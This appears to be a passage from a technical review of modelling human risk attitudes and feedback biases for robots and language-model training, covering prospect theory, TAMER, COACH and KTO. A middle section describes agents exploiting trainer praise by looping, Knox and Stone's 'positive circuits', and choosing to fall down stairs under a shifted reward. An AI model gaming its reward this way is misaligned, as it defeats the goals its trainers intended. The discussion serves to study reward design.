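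Observing the same person in several environments helps catch such errors. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if the same actions lead to sufficiently different results in the two. With limited data, environments that differ only slightly may not be enough. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the probabilities and that the person doesn't distort them, so estimating probability weighting as well requires further variation in the odds.

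Some predictions don't require fully separating reward, utility curvature and probability weighting. Kalouptsidi and colleagues showed that data can determine how people would behave under certain changes even if their rewards remain ambiguous (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also discusses their work). If an assistant only ever offers the woman in the opening example a 50% chance of a single prize, it can predict her price without knowing whether her utility is curved or she distorts probabilities. It does need to know this to predict her price for a 90% chance, because she might pay as much as $85 or as little as $59.

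## Do robots work better when they model partners with prospect theory?

A robot working beside someone has to predict her next move early enough to keep out of her way. In 2020, Kwon and colleagues set the pattern for testing whether CPT helps a robot do this. They fitted noisy rationality and CPT to people's choices in two tasks, then had a robot arm plan its movements with each model.

### A yellow light

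In the first task, 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk imagined returning a rental car as the light ahead turned yellow, and chose whether to accelerate or stop. Accelerating meant a $500 ticket if the light turned red, while stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. The light turned red either 5% or 95% of the time. Some questions stated the odds, some gave only a record of earlier cars (19 of 380 had met a red light), and some gave no odds. People had either eight seconds to answer or as long as they liked.

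Most people stopped in every condition. On average, stopping is the better choice when the chance of a red light is 95%, but the worse choice when it is 5%. For stopping to be worse at 5%, the late fine must be more than $25 (5% of $500). With the 1992 parameters, CPT predicts that people will still stop at 5% if the fine is below about $41.

Kwon and colleagues scored each model by the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its predicted shares and the actual shares, so lower is better. CPT averaged −5.7 and noisy rationality −3.3. If 80% of drivers stop, these scores correspond to predictions of about 77% for CPT and 68% for noisy rationality. CPT's whole advantage came from the 5% condition, where noisy rationality cannot predict that a majority will stop. The two models did equally well in the 95% condition.

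When one option was much better on average, people chose it 93% of the time. Kwon and colleagues conclude that people choose suboptimally mainly when the expected rewards are close, so CPT can help most in those cases.

### Two towers

In the second task, people stacked cups with a robot and could build either of two towers with nearly equal average payoffs. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one took less effort and earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. In an online version, 50 people watched five videos of each tower. The stable one stood every time and the unstable one stood once. Most people then said they would build the stable one. CPT scored −8.7 and noisy rationality −1.3.

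Ten members of the Stanford community then built towers with a real robot arm. Each person practiced for ten rounds, five with each model, and then did one recorded round per model. The noisy-rationality robot reached for the cup that starts the unstable tower, but people built the stable tower in 75% of trials, so the robot often reached for the cup the person wanted and had to plan a new movement.

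With the CPT robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance, which Kwon and colleagues treat as a sign of safety because interference lengthens the arm's path. The evidence on distance is borderline. They report p < 0.05, but their t-statistic of 2.24 for ten people gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.052. Participants felt they worked more efficiently with the CPT robot. They also rated it higher on how much they enjoyed the work and how well it understood them, but not significantly.

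### Would a simpler model have done as well?

These results show that a robot benefits from predicting its partner correctly, but they are much weaker evidence that it needs prospect theory to do so.

One problem is that Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the choices they had used to fit them. CPT has six parameters, including the noise, and noisy rationality has one. In the online tower study, the models had only one number to fit, the share of people who chose the stable tower. According to the Stanford AI Lab blog, that share was 84% in preliminary studies. Predicting an even split would then score about −1.4, so noisy rationality did about as well as a coin flip. With only one number to fit, any model that could favour the stable tower could have fitted the data almost perfectly.

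The very small p-values for model accuracy don't strengthen the evidence either. The tests appear to compare 30 random samples of each model's fitted parameters, since they have 29 degrees of freedom even though there were 50 participants. Drawing more samples would make the p-values smaller without adding participants.

Standard prospect theory actually gets the towers wrong. Its 1992 parameters give a 20% chance of winning a weight of about 26%, which makes the unstable tower more attractive. Expected utility with a slightly curved utility function gets them right:

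| Model | Value of stable tower | Value of unstable tower |
|---|---|---|
| Average points | 20 | 21 |
| CPT, 1992 parameters | 14.0 | 15.7 |
| Expected utility, x^0.9 | 14.8 | 13.2 |

With θ = 1, the expected-utility model predicts that 84% of people will choose the stable tower. Kwon and colleagues' CPT model could fit the same share because they re-estimated its parameters. It also fit simulated drivers who recklessly accelerated at a light that turned red 95% of the time. They present this as a strength, but fitting one share of choices is weak evidence for a model that can fit almost any share.

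In the laboratory, a robot that always expected the stable tower would presumably have done as well as the CPT robot. A robot that only counted what its partner had built during practice might have done as well too. In the survey, a rule that drivers stop at yellow lights would have predicted the majority's choice in every condition.

The best evidence for CPT is in the paper's appendix, where Kwon and colleagues tested the models on new choices. They had 17 people play two maze games, fitted the models to each person's path through one maze, and tested the predictions on the other. Each maze had two versions, one with a 95% chance and the other with a 5% chance. Players could see the rewards in both versions but did not know which one they were in. CPT predicted the test paths significantly better.

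The choices in these games also fit prospect theory's more distinctive predictions. Twelve of the 17 players gave up a certain 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. But fifteen of the 17 accepted a lower payoff of about 0.9 to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10, although the riskier path was better on average. A simple preference for safe options cannot explain the first choice, whereas cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 parameters predicts both.

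Even here, each person provided only one path, which is very little data for estimating six parameters. Kwon and colleagues allowed only weighting exponents between 0 and 1, which mostly make small probabilities count for more than they should, and this restriction may explain part of the success. They also did not include expected utility or any other model of caution in the comparison.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with too little data could overfit the extra parameters. Their method also required known values for the rewards and probabilities the robot's partner faced. All the tasks except the mazes involved a single choice.

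### Adapting to an unknown partner

A robot that meets a new partner doesn't know whether she will avoid risks or take them. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, designed an agent that works this out while it plays with its partner. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others.

The code and description in ASU RISE Lab's *Risky Overcooked* show how the method works. Two cooks make onion soup by putting three onions in a pot, fetching a dish and delivering the soup. Puddles block some of the shortest routes, and a cook who carries something through one may slip and lose it. She can cross the puddle, walk around it, or pass the object to her partner over a counter. Cautious pairs tend to coordinate so that neither has to cross a puddle, while risk-seeking pairs work more independently.

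Before the agent meets anyone, Smith and Zhang train policies for partners with different CPT parameters. They modify Q-learning so that each action's estimated value moves towards a CPT value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η(ρ(τ) − Q(s, a))

Here η is the learning rate, τ lists the value and probability of each possible outcome of the action, and ρ applies CPT to that list. Listing the outcomes lets Smith and Zhang distort the probabilities as well as the gains and losses, whereas Ratliff and Mazumdar transformed only the prediction error. Each simulated cook also reasons to a limited depth about what the other will do and chooses by quantal response.

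During play, the agent keeps a belief about which kind of partner it has and updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts with equal belief in a cautious, a risk-neutral and a risk-seeking partner, who would cross a certain puddle 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. If the partner crosses the puddle once, the probability that she is risk-seeking rises from 33% to 60%, and if she crosses it again, to 76%. The agent then acts to suit the partner it believes it has.

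This approach needs no human data in advance, because CPT supplies the range of possible partners. In simulations, teams with Smith and Zhang's agent performed significantly better, worked together more smoothly and followed the partner's risk preferences more closely than teams whose agent assumed a rational partner.

But the partners followed the same theory as the learner, as in Tung and colleagues' navigation simulation, so the results don't show that real people differ in the way CPT describes.

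### The cost of a wrong guess

Smith and Zhang also tested what happens when a robot misjudges a real person's attitude to risk. Their study, *What If I'm Wrong?*, appeared in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* in 2025, and they summarise it in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). The analysis covered 38 people, who each played seven risky games in which they shared a goal with the robot. The robot used a policy designed for either cautious or risk-seeking partners, which either matched the person's attitude to risk or was meant for the opposite one.

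When the robot was wrongly matched to its partner, the team earned less reward, completed fewer tasks and took longer to finish games. People also rated the robot as less trustworthy, and their trust fell over time. Teams with a cautious person took more risks than they did with a correctly matched robot, and teams with a risk-seeking person took fewer, so the robot's attempt to adapt pushed the team away from what its partner preferred.

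The experiment had no robot that assumed a risk-neutral partner, so it doesn't show whether a robot should model risk attitudes at all. Such a robot might have done worse than one with the correct model of its partner but better than one with the wrong model. If so, a designer would need to know how often the robot identifies its partner correctly before deciding whether to let it adapt. Smith and Zhang conclude that robots should plan for the possibility that their model is wrong, and suggest that a robot could repair trust by explaining its mistake.

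The researchers also created the two attitudes by telling people either that a large penalty was likely, to make them cautious, or that a small penalty was unlikely, to make them seek risk. Even a risk-neutral person would be cautious in the first case and take the risk in the second. The experiment therefore shows the harm of wrongly predicting how much risk a partner will take, whether or not she distorts probabilities. The researchers excluded from the analysis eight people who did not behave as the information was meant to make them behave, which probably made the remaining people fit the two categories better than partners outside the laboratory would.

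Asking partners about their attitudes may not be a reliable alternative. UC San Diego's *How Risk Averse Are Humans When Interacting with Robots* describes an experiment in which people chose between three routes through a grocery store, some of which passed close to shoppers with COVID-19. Faster routes brought more exposure but also a reward. People consistently took more risk than their earlier survey answers had suggested. The researchers decided to use prospect theory to program robots, but the gap could also mean people had not considered the reward when they answered the survey.

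A person's attitude to risk may also depend on whether the robot is her teammate or her opponent. Wille, Wiese and Pérez-Osorio (2026) compared the two roles in *Risk-Taking Behavior in Human-Robot Teams*, presented at that year's Human-Robot Interaction conference. If her attitude does depend on the role, a robot could not safely apply what it learned about her in one role to the other.

### Pushing back against a robot

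When a person and a robot hold the same object, the person also has to decide how much physical effort to put into guarding against the robot's mistakes. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of this decision with ten people. Each held a handle that the robot moved either straight towards a target 25 cm away or off to the left. The sideways force was 80% of what that person could hold for three seconds.

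Before each movement, participants either relaxed or pushed to the right in case the robot went left. They had half a second to reach the target. A screen showed the chance of a sideways movement, which stayed at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% throughout each block of trials. Half the participants started with the lowest chance and half with the highest.

Five people pushed more often as the chance of a disturbance rose. When the chance was 10%, they pushed less than 10% of the time in most cases, and when it was 90%, more than half of them pushed over 90% of the time. Lin and colleagues suggest that these people distort extreme probabilities, broadly as CPT predicts. But underestimating rare events is the opposite of what the 1992 weighting curve implies, and the choices can be explained without any distortion.

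Lin and colleagues' own payoffs show why. They set the value of success to 1 and of failure to −1, and let pushing guarantee success at an effort cost of C. If the chance of a disturbance is p, the advantage of pushing is

2p − C

so a person who sees the probability correctly should push whenever p is above C/2. With C = 1, that threshold is 50%. If her choices are noisy with θ = 5, she will push 2% of the time when the chance is 10%, and 98% of the time when it is 90%. She seems to underreact to rare disturbances and overreact to common ones only if we expect her to push exactly as often as the robot disturbs her.

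Lin and colleagues compared CPT with logistic regression, which they describe as purely data-driven. With these payoffs, however, logistic regression is mathematically the same as noisy rationality with an effort cost. It fitted about as well as CPT, with two parameters instead of four. The fitted values for the five people who adjusted show how little the choices reveal about probability weighting:

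| Participant | Pushes at a 10% chance (logistic fit) | Chance at which pushing becomes more likely than not (logistic fit) | Weight of a 10% chance (CPT fit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 55% | 1% |
| 3 | 7% | 55% | 33% |
| 5 | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| 6 | 3% | 48% | 40% |
| 7 | 5% | 51% | 45% |

All five behaved in much the same way, but the CPT fits imply that one of them nearly ignored a 10% chance and another treated it almost like a 50% chance. Differences in the fitted effort cost and noise offset these differences in weighting. Lin and colleagues report that the weighting parameters changed considerably when they started the fit from different values, and they don't claim that CPT is the best model.

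### People who always push

The other five participants pushed at every level of risk, or nearly every level. Two almost always pushed. For the other three, the logistic fits give a 62% to 80% rate of pushing when the chance of disturbance was 10%. Some of the group varied their behaviour only in their first block.

Lin and colleagues call this strategy strongly risk-averse, but it may only mean that these people didn't mind the effort. If C is close to zero, pushing is the best choice at every probability they faced, whatever their attitude to risk. In the CPT fits for this group, C is also close to zero, at 0.01, the lowest value allowed. One participant said only success mattered and the extra effort was not a concern. Another trusted themselves more than the robot, so they may not have believed the probability on the screen.

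A smooth weighting function adds nothing to the explanation when someone makes the same choice at every probability, because almost any curve will fit. The fitted exponents in this group ranged from 0.50 to 2.72. To find out whether these people respond to probability at all, an experimenter could make pushing harder until relaxing becomes worthwhile at a 10% chance of a disturbance. If someone then relaxed at 10% but still pushed at 90%, she would have pushed at every probability before because she found the effort easy. If she pushed at both even though she found pushing hard, she would seem to be following a rule that ignores the odds. Her response would then be a step function, with no pushing when a disturbance is impossible and constant pushing whenever one is possible.

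The difference between the groups also makes it risky to plan for an average person. Across all ten participants, the logistic fits imply pushing about 44% of the time at a 10% chance, a rate that describes none of them. A hierarchical model that assumes one bell-shaped distribution of attitudes would pull its estimates towards the average. Smith and Zhang's approach of keeping a belief over several types of partner could avoid this, provided one of the types always pushes.

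## What do praise, criticism and thumbs-up ratings measure?

A robot or other agent can learn from the praise, criticism or scores that people give it, instead of from watching what they do. Researchers call these judgements evaluative feedback. Experiments in which people trained simulated agents suggest that a score doesn't mean the same thing every time. People praise more than they criticise, and they judge an action against what they have come to expect of the agent. The obvious way to use the feedback is to treat each score as the reward for the agent's latest action and look for the behaviour that earns the highest total, but this works only if a score's meaning stays the same.

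### Teachers who mostly praise

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to mix flour and eggs in a bowl, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The participants' only input was a score between −1 and 1, which they sent by dragging a bar with the mouse. Sophie used Q-learning and treated the scores as ordinary rewards. All but one participant taught it the task.

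On average, 69.8% of the scores were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still performing badly, so its improvement can't fully explain the positive scores. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) gives the number as 16 of the 18 participants, citing a 2008 article by Thomaz and Breazeal. Several participants said they thought Sophie would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have stopped criticising Sophie because it didn't visibly react.

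Participants could score an object by clicking on it, and 15 of the 18 praised the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. They probably meant "use this next" rather than praise for something Sophie had done, but the algorithm treated the score as a reward for the current state of the kitchen. In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the agent to accept such guidance, and it learned significantly better on several measures.

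Knox and Stone found the same leniency in data from 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five of them gave more praise than criticism in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents cleared fewer than ten lines a game, but their trainers still gave them more praise than criticism.

### Why praise can keep an agent from finishing

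Suppose a robot is one step away from its charging dock. Its trainer gives it +2 for docking, which ends the session, +1 for any other step towards the dock and −0.5 for a step away. These scores seem sensible, but a robot that steps back and then forward again gains 0.5 each time. Whether it ever docks depends on its discount factor, which sets how much it values later scores:

| Discount factor | Value of docking now | Value of stepping back and forth forever |
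|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 2 | unlimited |

Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. Raising the score for docking can help, but with a discount factor of 1, no finite score can exceed the total from endless praise.

Shifting the baseline also breaks the loop. If the robot subtracts 0.5 from every score, a step back scores −1, a step forward 0.5 and docking 1.5, so the robot docks whatever its discount factor. But too large a shift is dangerous. Suppose the robot subtracts 1.5, does not discount, and stands ten steps from the dock beside a staircase. Walking to the dock now scores −4 in total. Falling down the stairs ends the session, and if the trainer gives −2 for a fall, it scores −3.5 after the shift, so the robot chooses to fall. Knox and Stone reject making all scores negative because the designer would have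 to know in advance that every way of ending the task is good.

TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, avoids the problem by ignoring future scores. It learns to predict the score a person would give each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. To test other discount factors, Knox and Stone used models of 19 trainers' scores from the car task and had an agent maximise the total score under each model. With a discount factor of 1, the agent did as badly as possible under all 19 models, and with 0.99 it did so under 18.

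Those people had trained an agent that ignored the future, so they might have scored differently if they had seen it go in circles. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which 42 people each taught a robot to find water in a small maze. Each robot had the same discount factor in training as in the test. The robots reached the water less often as the discount factor rose. People adapted, and most of those whose robots had a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 criticised more than they praised. Even so, 35 of the 42 gave scores that created at least one positive circuit.

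A better solution is to let the praise continue after the goal. If docking puts our robot back two steps from the dock, it can earn 3 points every two moves by docking repeatedly, compared with 0.5 for stepping back and forth. Adding a constant to every score no longer changes which behaviour is best, because the robot collects the constant whatever it does. When Knox and Stone changed the maze this way, people trained robots about equally well with every discount factor below 1.

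Robots that gave more weight to future rewards also learned more about the goal itself. After training the robots, the researchers blocked the usual path. Nine of the 19 successfully trained robots with a discount factor of 0.99 still found the water, but none with a factor of 0 or 0.7 did. However, the environment was small enough for these robots to recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per move. A robot that mostly updated the squares near it, as it would have to in a large environment, needed 272 moves on average to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for one that updated every square. Knox and Stone think praise made the familiar squares look better than the unexplored ones, which started at a value of zero.

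### Better or worse than usual

A person can praise an action on one occasion and criticize the same action on another. This is harder to correct than leniency would be if it only added a constant to each score. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the problem in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, using people who trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain squares.

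Each participant watched the dog make three trips and scored every step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). On the third trip, every dog took the same route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. The first two trips differed. Some participants had seen the dog walk straight through the forbidden squares, some had seen the same detour as on the third trip, and some had seen the best route. They gave these scores for the first step of the third trip:

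| Earlier trips | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Through the forbidden squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the dog's detour when it was an improvement on the dog's earlier behaviour and criticise it otherwise. That earlier behaviour seems to serve as a reference point, as in prospect theory. The experiment can't show whether people were loss averse, because we don't know if they saw the improvement and the deterioration as equally large.

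MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's scores approximate the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in situation s and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the value of behaving as usual from the start. An action's score is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose three actions are worth 2, 6 and 10. If the dog almost always takes the worst action, V is about 2 and the middle action scores +4. Once the dog has learned to take the best action, V is about 10 and the middle action scores −4. The best action's score falls from +8 to 0. This would explain why trainers often give less feedback as an agent improves, though they may also get tired.

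The data only partly support this proposal. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, but people gave it a clearly negative score. They may have been comparing it with the best route as well as with its own past, or punishing it for ignoring their earlier criticism. The researchers had programmed its route in advance, so it could not respond to feedback. The dog that got worse should also have scored lowest, because its advantage was lowest, but its scores did not differ significantly from those of the dog that stayed the same.

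### Learning from the advantage

If a score is an advantage, an agent can use it directly to adjust how likely it is to take each action. MacGlashan and colleagues call their method COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. After action a receives a score f, COACH changes the agent's parameters w by

Δw = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, α is a learning rate, and ∇ is the direction in which changing the parameters raises that probability fastest. The division stops common actions from dominating just because they receive more scores. For example, if an agent chooses between two actions by a Boltzmann formula and currently takes each half the time, then with α = 0.1, a score of +1 raises the probability of the action it just took from 50% to 52.5%. A score of −1 lowers it to 47.5%, and no score leaves it unchanged.

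When the scores are advantages, these changes lead on average towards higher long-run reward, and the agent settles on behaviour that no small change would improve. The same holds if a person adds the same amount of praise to every action in a given situation, because the extra praise cancels out on average. COACH therefore still works with a lenient trainer, as long as the leniency doesn't depend on the agent's action.

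In a simulated test, MacGlashan and colleagues crossed three learners with three kinds of artificial teacher, running each combination 99 times. The agent had to walk around a row of bad squares to reach a goal:

| What the teacher scored | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the goal and the bad squares | Learned well | Sometimes failed | Poor, but reasonable once scores could also affect earlier steps |
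| Whether each action was right | Failed, by looping | Slightly the best | Nearly as good |
| The advantage | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still failing after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never succeeded | The best |

Each learner did best with the feedback it was designed for, so the choice between them depends on how people give feedback. The third teacher computed the advantage exactly, whereas a person has to guess the agent's habits by watching it.

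The researchers then used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned only the three simplest and tended to forget what it had learned. In one case, the trainer had praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball. Praising it once more made it drive off, because one point of praise was less than TAMER had predicted and so lowered its estimate for staying still. With COACH, any praise strengthens the behaviour. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how both algorithms worked, and the study made no comparison with ordinary users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) presents Deep COACH, which extends the approach to agents that learn from raw pixels in the game Minecraft.

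For reward inference, this means that a learner should record what the agent usually did when a person scored it. In the example with three actions, averaging the middle action's scores of +4 and −4 gives zero, which describes neither its value nor the person's opinion of it at either time. (A score can also drift towards the person's previous scores, which is a form of anchoring.)

### When silence carries meaning

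COACH learns nothing when a person gives no score. Yet a dog trainer who rewards every correct trick with a treat is also telling the dog something when she withholds one. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, classified 227 online training sessions by whether people responded more than half the time to correct actions and to incorrect ones:

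| Strategy | Correct actions | Incorrect actions | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Usually praised | Usually silence | 125 |
| Balanced | Usually praised | Usually criticised | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually criticised | 6 |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | 3 |

In more than half of the sessions, therefore, silence was usually mild criticism. This could also explain the surplus of praise in Sophie's kitchen, since a person who expresses disapproval by saying nothing will seem kinder than she is.

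Loftin and colleagues turn this into an observation model with three parameters. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ⁺ if she thinks the action was correct, and μ⁻ if she thinks it was incorrect. The probability of silence is then

(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a correct action, and εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after an incorrect one.

A reward-focused trainer with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 is silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of incorrect ones. If the agent starts with a 50% probability that an action was wrong, the trainer's silence raises it to 86%. For a punishment-focused trainer with the two values of μ swapped, silence makes it 86% likely that the action was right. For a balanced trainer with equal values of μ, silence doesn't change the probability.

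One of their two algorithms must be told the trainer's strategy, while the other infers it during training. In online studies, both learned from less feedback than methods that treat feedback as numbers to maximise. But their model assumes that feedback depends only on whether the action was right. If a reward-focused trainer stops praising a correct action because the agent now always takes it, the algorithm may count her silence as evidence that the action is wrong and abandon it. To avoid this, the model would have to let μ⁺ rise as the agent improves.

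### From a thumbs-up to a training loss

Chatbot users can rate a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The usual methods of training language models need pairs of answers to the same prompt, so they can't use these ratings directly. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for single ratings called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization.

The derivation starts from RLHF, which looks for a model π that earns a high average reward without moving too far from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. If β sets the penalty for moving away, the best model for answers y to a prompt x is

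π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Taking logarithms shows that the reward r equals β times the log-probability ratio

R(x, y) = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The change in an answer's probability can therefore stand in for its reward. An answer that has become about 150 times as likely has an R of 5.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF that trains no separate reward model, applies this to pairs. Its loss is −log σ(β(R_preferred − R_rejected)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and the unknown term for the prompt cancels because both answers share it. With a single rating there is no second answer to subtract. Ethayarajh and colleagues subtract a reference point instead, which is the average R over all the answers the model might now give:

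z₀ = KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the reference model. The value of an answer is then

v = λ_D σ(β(R − z₀)) if the answer is desirable, and v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − R)) if it is undesirable.

The loss is the average of λ_D − v or λ_U − v, so training pushes desirable answers above the reference point and undesirable ones below it.

Suppose β = 0.1, both weights are 1, and an answer with a thumbs-up has an R of 5. If z₀ is 2, the answer's value is σ(0.3), or about 0.57. If the model has drifted so far that z₀ is also 5, the value is only 0.5, so the model gains nothing by changing its answers indiscriminately. Sampling new answers to compute z₀ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. They match prompts in a training batch with answers to other prompts, average R over these pairs, and replace any negative result with zero.

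### How well does it train language models?

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) did at least as well as DPO in most of the tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues. They applied both methods to Zephyr, a language model that had already learned to imitate example answers, using the same preference data. KTO treated the preferred answer in each pair as desirable and the other as undesirable. The resulting scores were:

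| Benchmark | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 40.0 | 53.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 44.1 | 52.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 58.2 | 58.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.9 |
| TyDi QA (questions in several languages) | 36.5 | 31.2 |

KTO and DPO did about equally well on Pythia models. On Llama models that had not first learned from example answers, KTO did significantly better at 7 and 30 billion parameters, partly because DPO's answers became long and rambling. In a human evaluation with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, workers compared each method's answers with reference answers to 214 prompts. They preferred KTO's answers to the reference 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%.

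KTO also needed less data than DPO. On one data set, it did better than DPO even when trained on only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO could match DPO even after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable answers, as long as they increased the weight on the rest.

However, most of these ratings were converted from comparisons between two answers, not given as thumbs-ups. The preferred answer in a pair may still be bad, and the rejected one may still be good. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their conversion naive and leave a better one to future work. People who rate one answer at a time may also judge it against the chatbot's usual quality, as people did with the virtual dog. Comparisons between two answers don't test this.

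Ethayarajh and colleagues partly attribute KTO's success to how it handles unreliable ratings. An example's influence on training is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is greatest at the reference point. At β(R − z₀) = ±5, it is about 1/38 of that maximum. If an answer has a thumbs-up but the model has learned to give it a very low probability, KTO mostly ignores the rating. This helps if the rating is a mistake, but KTO can also ignore a correct rating that is hard to learn from, so they expect DPO to do better when preferences are consistent and contain little noise.

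KTO is less suited to measuring how strongly people prefer something. When only two answers are possible and people disagree about which is better, DPO stops changing their relative probability at a point that depends on the size of the majority. The researchers' proof for KTO with equal weights implies that every update instead favours the majority's answer, whether the majority is 51% or 99%, so training for long enough would lead to nearly the same result in both cases. The researchers acknowledge that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

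### How much prospect theory is left?

KTO keeps the idea of a reference point and the S-shape of prospect theory's value function, which flattens in both directions. But it replaces the power function with the logistic function σ because the power function made training numerically unstable. For a desirable answer with β = 0.1 and default weights, the two compare as follows, measuring KTO's value from its level at the reference point:

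| Distance from the reference point | Prospect theory, 1992 parameters | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| +20 | 14.0 | 0.38 |
| +10 | 7.6 | 0.23 |
| −10 | −17.1 | −0.23 |
| −20 | −31.4 | −0.38 |

KTO and prospect theory measure value in different units, but we can compare how they weight losses relative to gains. Prospect theory counts a loss 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, while KTO weights them equally. As gains and losses get larger, KTO's values level off completely, while those in prospect theory keep growing. KTO also has no probability weighting, since people don't see how likely a language model was to give each answer.

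The default weights, λ_D = λ_U = 1, include no loss aversion. Changing them would not quite add it, because which weight an answer gets depends on whether a person liked it, whereas prospect theory's λ depends on which side of the reference point an outcome falls. A desirable answer keeps the weight λ_D even when its R is below z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the two weightings would match only if training had moved every desirable answer above the reference point and every undesirable one below it.

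Their experiments with Zephyr show which parts of the design matter for training:

| Version of KTO | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Value function concave everywhere, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| Undesirable answers weighted twice as much (λ_D = 0.5) | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Desirable answers weighted twice as much (λ_D = 2) | 43 | 45.3 |

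The S-shape and the reference point both help. The version closest to prospect theory's loss aversion weights undesirable answers twice as much as desirable ones, and it does much worse than the default on both benchmarks. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of undesirable ones, after adjusting for how many of each the data contain. This is the opposite of loss aversion, although they suggest that more weight on undesirable answers may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

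These results show what trains a good model, but they aren't evidence of how people value text. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe β as the degree of risk aversion, but their recommended settings range from 0.05 to 0.5 depending on the model and its earlier training. A person's attitude to risk would not depend on which model is being trained. The S-shape could help simply because it limits the influence of bad labels. The researchers themselves write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from the way people perceive the quality of text.

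KTO also uses its value function differently from the CPT models of Kwon and colleagues, which predict people's choices. KTO trains the language model to maximise a supposed human value. It assumes that the ratings are right, so if users were loss averse and gave a thumbs-down to every small disappointment, KTO would not correct for it.

Later work has adopted KTO mainly as a training technique. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) adapts it to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual. *MR-Align* cites KTO's robustness to unequal numbers of good and bad examples as an advantage, and explains λ only as a constant that keeps the loss from going negative.

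In KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer against a reference point, which is everything the model might have written. They estimate this reference point, z₀, from changes in the model's probabilities, which users don't see. They note that people probably give too much weight to answers they have rated recently, so KTO's biased estimate of z₀ may be no worse than a person's own. Researchers could test the assumption by repeating the virtual dog experiment with a chatbot, showing some people a run of poor answers and others a run of excellent ones, then asking everyone to rate the same mediocre answer. If the first group gave more thumbs-ups, the difference would show how far the reference point had moved, and researchers could check whether z₀ moved with it.

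## How can anchoring and overconfidence be modelled?

Risk aversion and loss aversion affect how much a person wants an option. Anchoring and overconfidence are errors of judgement, so a learner has to represent them in other parts of the observation model. Anchoring changes the number a person reports, while overconfidence changes the probabilities she has in mind when she chooses.

### Anchoring on an earlier number

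Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to drift towards a number the person has recently seen or given. The simplest model is a weighted average:

report = (1 − a) × true judgement + a × previous number

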